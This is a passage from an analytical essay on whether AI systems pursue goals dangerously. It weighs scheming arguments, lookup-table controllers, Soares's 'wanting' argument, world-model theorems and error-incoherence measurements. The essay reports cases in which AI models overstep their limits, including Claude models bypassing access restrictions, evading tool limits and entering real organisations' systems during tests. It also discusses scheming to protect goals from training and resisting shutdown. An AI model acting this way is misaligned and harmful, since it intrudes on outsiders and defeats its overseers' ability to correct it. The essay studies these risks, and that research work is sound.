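
Belrose and Pope's next argument is that an explicit inner objective might not tell us much about what a system will do. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for *N* plans for an operation. A classifier, trained on past cases, estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Suppose these are some of the plans:

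| Plan | How often the language model suggests it | Classifier's estimate | Real chance of a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate with the usual checks | 1 in 2 | 2% | 2% |
| Operate with extra checks | 1 in 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Keep cleaning the operating room and never operate | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 40% |

With 20 suggestions, the planner will probably choose extra checks. With 10 million, it will almost certainly find the cleaning plan and choose it, because the classifier has learned to associate cleaning with safety. More search makes the planner worse at avoiding lawsuits, but according to Belrose and Pope, it wouldn't lead to scheming. A plan to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery would score worse than one that used the same space to mention more cleaning.

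The planner is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it searches for the plan that scores best on an explicit objective. But "avoid lawsuits" poorly describes what the whole system does. The answer to the question in their footnote is therefore that internal search is not sufficient for a system to pursue an outcome coherently.

It is less convincing as evidence that inner objectives are generally harmless. The planner is harmless in this way because its classifier is so bad at predicting what would happen. A better classifier would predict that patients sue hospitals that never treat them, and it might also predict that blackmail sometimes works. Carlsmith's argument is about AIs that understand the world well, including their own training. Wentworth accepted that an inner symbol might not match anything in the world, but expected training to push it towards a rough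 match with real things.

Overall, Wentworth thought the main point of this part of the essay is probably mostly true of language models and false of humans.

### Which arguments work without a slot?

Belrose and Pope conclude that there is perhaps a 0.1 per cent chance of scheming emerging unintentionally. That is too confident, because they discuss only counting and simplicity arguments. Carlsmith pointed out that his 2023 report also contains two arguments about the route that training takes. These two arguments depend on a goal slot to very different degrees.

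The first argument needs no goal slot. An AI might pick up a long-term goal because pursuing it usually goes along with high reward. Once the AI understood how training works, it could realise that performing well would help it reach that goal. People often reason this way, though their minds are messy and nobody has found a goal slot in them. For example, job applicants and politicians misrepresent their motives to those who select them.

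A critic in the comments objected that selection alone proves little, since a lookup table can also be selected for performing well. On this view, the comparison with people works only if AIs can also reason about consequences and act on the result. The critic accepted that training an AI intensively on tasks judged by their outcomes may well produce lasting reasoning of that kind.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that the AI will have a long-term goal. Carlsmith notes that training penalises such a goal whenever it leads the AI to give up reward now for something later. Developers could also add situations designed to expose the goal, though this works best before the AI understands that it is in training.

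The second argument is that training might turn an AI into a schemer because that is the easiest way to raise its reward. Suppose an AI wants gold coins within each episode, but pursues them imperfectly. Removing the time limit from this goal would give it a reason to do whatever training rewards. With a goal slot, this might be a small edit. In a messy network, training would have to redirect heuristics, habits and patterns of attention that were all directed at the current episode, and perhaps build new mechanisms for long-term reasoning, in tiny steps that each increased the reward. Carlsmith thinks that messiness makes small improvements to a non-schemer comparatively easier, so this argument is much weaker without a slot.

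The simplicity argument for scheming is weak even if AIs have a goal slot. The argument is that training favours simple goals, and that schemers can have a wider range of simple goals. But any capable AI has to understand complicated concepts such as honesty anyway. Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion weights uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up a millionth of the model, so a simpler goal would save very few weights.

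Messiness also reduces what an AI could gain by scheming. Many accounts of scheming assume that an AI can protect its goals by performing well, because training then won't change them. Carlsmith compares such an AI to a person who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them stack better. If the person's values and skills depend on the same parts of the brain, they might end up obsessed with bricks, or at least preferring different charities. An AI that foresaw such changes to its goals would have less reason to scheme, unless it also wanted something that didn't depend on those goals staying the same, such as more power for AIs in general. An AI that wrongly believed its goals were safe might scheme anyway.

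## Can a network with no goal representation be dangerous?

To scheme, an AI has to represent a good deal, including its own situation and the likely results of its choices. A system that represents far less could still do serious harm. To see how much less, we can define danger by its effects alone. A system pursues an outcome dangerously if the outcome is harmful, the system brings it about from many starting points, and it keeps doing so when people try to stop it.

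On the dispositional account, a network dangerously pursues a goal if it is disposed to cause harm and to counteract attempts to stop it. The second condition separates dangerous pursuit from an ordinary accident. A burst water main can flood a street, but it doesn't prevent an engineer from shutting off the supply. A controller that kept turning the supply back on would be a worse problem, whether or not it represented a goal internally.

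### A copy of a perfect planner

Suppose a planner runs a pumping station. Its goal entry reads "water flowing", and water flows only if the power is on, the valve is open and the pump is running. One night the water starts to flood the houses downstream. Whatever the staff turn off, the planner works out how to get the water flowing again. An engineer notes what it does in all eight possible situations:

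| Power | Valve | Pump | What the planner does | Number of situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | open or closed | on or off | connects the backup power | 4 |
| on | closed | on or off | opens the valve | 2 |
| on | open | off | starts the pump | 1 |
| on | open | on | waits | 1 |

The engineer then replaces the planner with a machine that stores these eight responses and looks up the right one. If the staff cut the power, close the valve and stop the pump, the new machine restores the flow in three actions, exactly as the planner would. Like the corridor robot with a table of moves, it has no state that represents the outcome. It still floods the houses, so a system can pursue an outcome dangerously without a goal representation.

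The planner used a goal representation to choose the responses that the engineer copied, but an inspector who opened the finished machine would find only the responses. Training can copy a planner in a similar way, as it did when a network learned chess from a search program's estimates.

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used a similar machine to argue that the right behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. It searches again each time the person replies. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of all its clever remarks. He compares it to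 someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the fault in Block's machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes as Block claims. This dispute matters less to whether the machine is dangerous than to whether it is intelligent. If the programmers had chosen replies that would talk people out of their savings, the machine would take as much money as a swindler who gave the same replies, and it would have an answer to every doubt its victims raised.

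### Too many situations to list

Block considered the objection that nobody could build such a machine. English has perhaps 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the programmers have up to 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations to consider, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is logically possible. That is a fair reply about definitions, but assessing a real network requires knowing what could physically exist.

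A pumping station with 100 yes-or-no features has 2<sup>100</sup> possible situations, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that wrote a billion entries a second would need about 40 trillion years to fill in a table with a response to each one. A network with a trillion weights has only one weight for every 10<sup>18</sup> or so situations, so it can't store a separate response to each. It has to *generalise*, which means responding to new situations based on what they share with others.

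A system can generalise without representing a goal. The eight responses at the pumping station reduce to three rules: connect the power if it is off, otherwise open the valve if it is closed, otherwise start the pump if it is off. If the station had 100 safeguards, each with its own switch, 100 rules of this kind would cover all 2<sup>100</sup> situations and restore the flow in at most 100 actions. A list a few pages long could defeat every combination of safeguards, and nothing in it would represent flowing water.

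The list works only because each safeguard has its own remedy. If connecting the backup power closed the valve, and opening the valve cut the power, the rules would repeat those two steps forever. A planner with an accurate model of the station could look for another way, such as a bypass pipe, or establish that there isn't one. An engineer could add rules for each troublesome combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The amount of inner structure a compact network needs therefore depends on how much the obstacles interact.

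Block also discussed a proposal to define intelligence as sensible behaviour that a system achieves *without* such an explosion. He answered that this condition concerns internal processing, so anyone who adds it has given up on defining intelligence by behaviour. The same holds for goals. The argument that real networks must have inner structure because they are small is about how they work, and it needs evidence about what that structure is.

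### Long tasks and wanting

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has argued that dangerous persistence comes with ability, whatever the mechanism. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, counts an AI as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals without claiming to know how it worked. This is almost exactly the dispositional account. The argument runs roughly as follows:

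1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system can finish such tasks reliably only if it returns to its target after each obstacle.
3. To keep returning to a target is to want it in the behaviourist sense.
4. Therefore, an AI that is good at long tasks wants something in this sense.
5. What it wants may differ from what its developers trained it to pursue.
6. If people try to shut it down, they are one more obstacle for it to overcome.

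Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Resources for Chapter 3*, in the book's online supplement, says that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, by anticipating obstacles, adapting to changes and staying on target. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post about the book on the blog Computational Complexity, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. An AI could lack desires in the ordinary sense without refuting the argument, though, because the supplement defines wanting by behavior alone.

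The argument is weakest where it moves from finishing tasks to resisting people. A chess program wins whatever its opponent plays, and Soares counts this as a limited kind of wanting. But the program compensates only for chess moves, and does nothing if the opponent tips over the board. A language agent may likewise get past every obstacle in a task, then take up a completely different task when its user changes the prompt. Critics of Soares's essay objected that such an agent wants things in his sense, but that arguments about AI risk concern an AI whose wants people can't change.

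An AI that is able to do long tasks must be able to persist against the obstacles in those tasks. But it will persist against people only if people were among the obstacles in training, or if its ways of dealing with other obstacles carry over to people. According to a review posted under the essay, an AI might also want to act with integrity, and this could outweigh its wish to finish the task. The review accepts that companies are working to make AI better at long tasks, and that their success will bring more of the behaviour Soares describes.

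### What a general agent has to contain

If ability at long tasks required some particular inner structure, researchers could look for it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this kind. People use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

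- The environment has a finite number of states, and its rules never change. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent has at least two possible actions. It takes its goal as an input and never chooses at random.
- The goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences.
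- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any policy could have.

Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and let *P̂* be the estimate that an experimenter can work out from the agent's policy. Then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives the largest possible error when *P* is 0.5:

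| Longest sequence of subgoals | Agent at least 90% as successful as the best | Agent at least 50% as successful as the best |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences.

The proof works by giving the agent choices. In a simplified case, suppose a lever opens a hatch 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter tells the agent to pull it 100 times and aim for one of two results: the hatch opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. The agent shows its choice by its first move. A competent agent will aim for "more than *k*" when *k* is 60 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 80. It switches when *k* is close to 70, so the experimenter can infer from the switch how often the lever works.

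Richens and colleagues tried a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents violated the last assumption because they failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered a model with a low average error, and this error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments that an agent can only partly observe.

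Agents that care only about the result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can do its task perfectly even when no one can infer anything about the probabilities from its policy.

### Why a world model is not a goal

A world model of the pumping station would show that opening the valve lets the water through. That information is as useful to someone who wants to stop the flood as to someone who wants to cause it. In the theorem, the experimenter supplies the goal, and the world model stays the same when the goal changes.

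Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a world model and a policy. Their method derives a world model from a policy and its goals, so it can't be used to identify an agent's goal when that goal is unknown.

"Contain" is also weaker than it sounds. The method uses only the agent's policy, so an astronomically large table with a line for every state and every goal would contain a world model in the same sense. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the model exists in the policy but have not shown how the agent uses it, for instance to plan. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a Block-style machine or show that a compact network must develop a separate part that makes predictions. They make a similar criticism of the *good regulator* theorem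 of 1970, which is supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Its conditions allow a controller that does the same thing in every state.

The theorem applies only to networks that can pursue many goals on request, which already take a goal as input. It therefore also doesn't cover a machine with one fixed goal, such as the copy of the planner. For the networks it does cover, it supports part of Soares's case, that a network that can do long, varied tasks has the knowledge it would need to get past many new obstacles, including ones that people put in its way. The theorem doesn't show whether the network would use that knowledge against them.

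### Habits that look like purposes

A network might have learned habits that usually help, without any state that represents the goal they serve, which would make it neither a table nor a planner. *The Road to Wanting*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, compares simple systems by how well they work when something goes wrong. A basic thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room cools and trips the heater's switch. If the strip sticks at 67°F, the heater will keep running, because no part of the thermostat predicts that the reading will change.

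The golden digger wasp is a little more complicated. She drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the check, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and checked the burrow again. She did this forty times in a row. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the check after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the second wasp *behaves* as though she learned from experience, but they allow that she may only have had slightly more flexible reflexes.

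A driver who has memorised a series of turns is less able to adapt than one who has a street map. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection favoured each small step from memorised responses towards prediction and planning, because each step helped animals overcome more kinds of obstacles.

A habit can be broad, however. Suppose developers train a network on thousands of tasks in which something blocks the obvious route, and reward it only for finishing. The habit "if something blocks an action, try another way" would help it finish nearly all of them, and would not be tied to any particular outcome. In the pumping station, a network with this habit might treat a blown fuse, a jammed valve and a padlock a worker had just fitted as the same kind of problem.

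How far such a habit carries into new situations depends on whether they resemble the ones in training. A planner's persistence depends instead on what its model predicts. Experimenters could use this difference to tell the two apart:

| Test | Habit of getting past blocks | Pursuit of an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction blocks something that the task doesn't require | Gets past it anyway | Leaves it alone |
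| A safeguard resembles nothing in training | Often stops, or repeats what has just failed | Looks for a way past it |
| Somebody else brings the outcome about | May carry on | Stops |

In a capable language model, the distinction is less sharp. To "try another way", the model has to think of one, so it constructs a subgoal such as "find another copy of the file", uses it for a few steps and drops it. The model then has temporary goal representations that serve a lasting habit. This combination is one form that messy goal-directedness could take, and it could get much further in new situations than habit alone. The network would still contain no lasting representation of a harmful outcome for an inspector to find.

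This is somewhat reassuring, because a system of this kind has no reason to save up resources for later or to protect itself between tasks, and on its next task it might undo what it did on the last one. The harm would come from what it did to finish each task, so the amount of harm would depend on how many tasks people gave it and what it had access to.

### What models did in 2026

Recent incidents with AI agents fit this description fairly well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of conduct by its Claude models: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting round data access restrictions, and evading the limits on one of their own tools. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal. It has since stopped giving models live web access in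 internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Most of this conduct involves getting past obstacles, and none of it requires an aim beyond finishing a task. But a model with a further aim could have done the same things. These reports don't show which explanation is right, and it is hard even to say how common such conduct is.

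Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious, which makes the rate about one case in 120 million transcripts.

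By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a test in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off.

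The two figures come from different models and count different things, but much of the gap is probably due to opportunity, since most of the 481 million transcripts gave a model no chance to reach an outside system. The dispositional account asks what a system would do across varied circumstances, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those circumstances gave the system an opportunity to misbehave.

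The definition of dangerous pursuit also requires that the system keep going when people try to stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects outsiders, but ending the task at the first attempt also prevents anyone from seeing whether the model would have tried again.

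We would learn more from comparing models than from single incidents. If models became readier to use any available means simply by becoming more able, the most able models would break rules most often on the same test. If equally able models broke rules at very different rates, differences in their training would be the likelier explanation. A low rate on a test would still not guarantee good conduct elsewhere, since a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

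### Lessons from ape language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming could repeat the mistakes of 1970s research into whether apes could master human language. In their view, those earlier researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

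The warning applies to the incidents of 2026. Even a well-documented report of a model getting past a restriction is an anecdote, because it doesn't include the comparisons needed to tell a habit from a goal. An experimenter could make those comparisons by running the same task with the restriction moved somewhere harmless, or with a permitted route left open, and counting how often the model still broke the rules.

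However, the warning concerns what researchers may conclude about a model's aims. When a model enters an organisation's systems, the organisation suffers the same intrusion whether the model was scheming, following a habit or misreading its instructions. The explanation still matters for predicting what the model will do next and for choosing a remedy.

### Are the errors coherent or scattered?

One way to get beyond anecdotes is to run the same task many times. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models go wrong in a consistent direction, as they would if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a scattered way. They divided error into *bias*, the consistent part, and *variance*, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

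error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

They call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, and three models each answer it four times:

| Answers | Bias<sup>2</sup> | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 10, 16, 10, 16 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

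The top two models are equally inaccurate, but only the one that always answers 13 makes the same error every time. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. In several settings, larger models were also more incoherent than smaller ones. This fits the "hot mess" theory that the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal. If that pattern continues, Hägele and colleagues expect failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong objective.

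This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a single hidden goal causes most of capable models' errors. It is also some evidence against Soares, who expected success at long tasks to go with steadier pursuit of a target. But it doesn't contradict him directly, because a model could pursue its target steadily in successful runs and act incoherently in failed ones.

There are two reasons not to take more comfort from this result. The first is that it depends on what the researchers measure. A system that pursues an outcome flexibly will take different actions when it meets different obstacles, so its actions would look scattered even if they all produced the same outcome. The controller at the pumping station connects the power on one occasion and opens the valve on another, but the water flows both times.

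The other reason is that rare conduct always looks incoherent on this measure. If a model breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, and we score each violation as an error of 1, then the bias squared is *p*<sup>2</sup>, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. In the AI Security Institute's test, *p* was 9/43, so the error-incoherence would be 79 per cent. It would be the same if Claude had broken the rule for one clear reason, in exactly those runs where doing so helped. Researchers would have to sort the runs by whether breaking the rule would have helped before they could learn anything about the model's goals from this figure.

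### What it takes to remove a danger

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes using interventions to separate systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". Robot A stores a goal, but anyone can overwrite it. A system that also stabilises its goal could restore it after somebody changes it, and would be much harder to correct.

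A system can be dangerous whether it stores a goal or only appears to have one. The copy of the planner would fail any test for stored goals and still flood the houses. But the difference does affect the remedy. If the staff manage to delete "open the valve" from the copy's responses, they can stop the flood by closing the valve, and it will stay closed. If they delete the same action from the planner, it may use the bypass pipe instead. To stop the planner reliably, they would have to change its goal, which takes a single edit if they can find the entry.

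A trained network has no readable list of responses. Developers could train it not to open the valve, but if it did so because of a broad tendency to get past obstacles, that tendency might survive and lead it to bypass the next safeguard. They would have to test the network on safeguards that were not in its training to find out whether they had removed the tendency itself.
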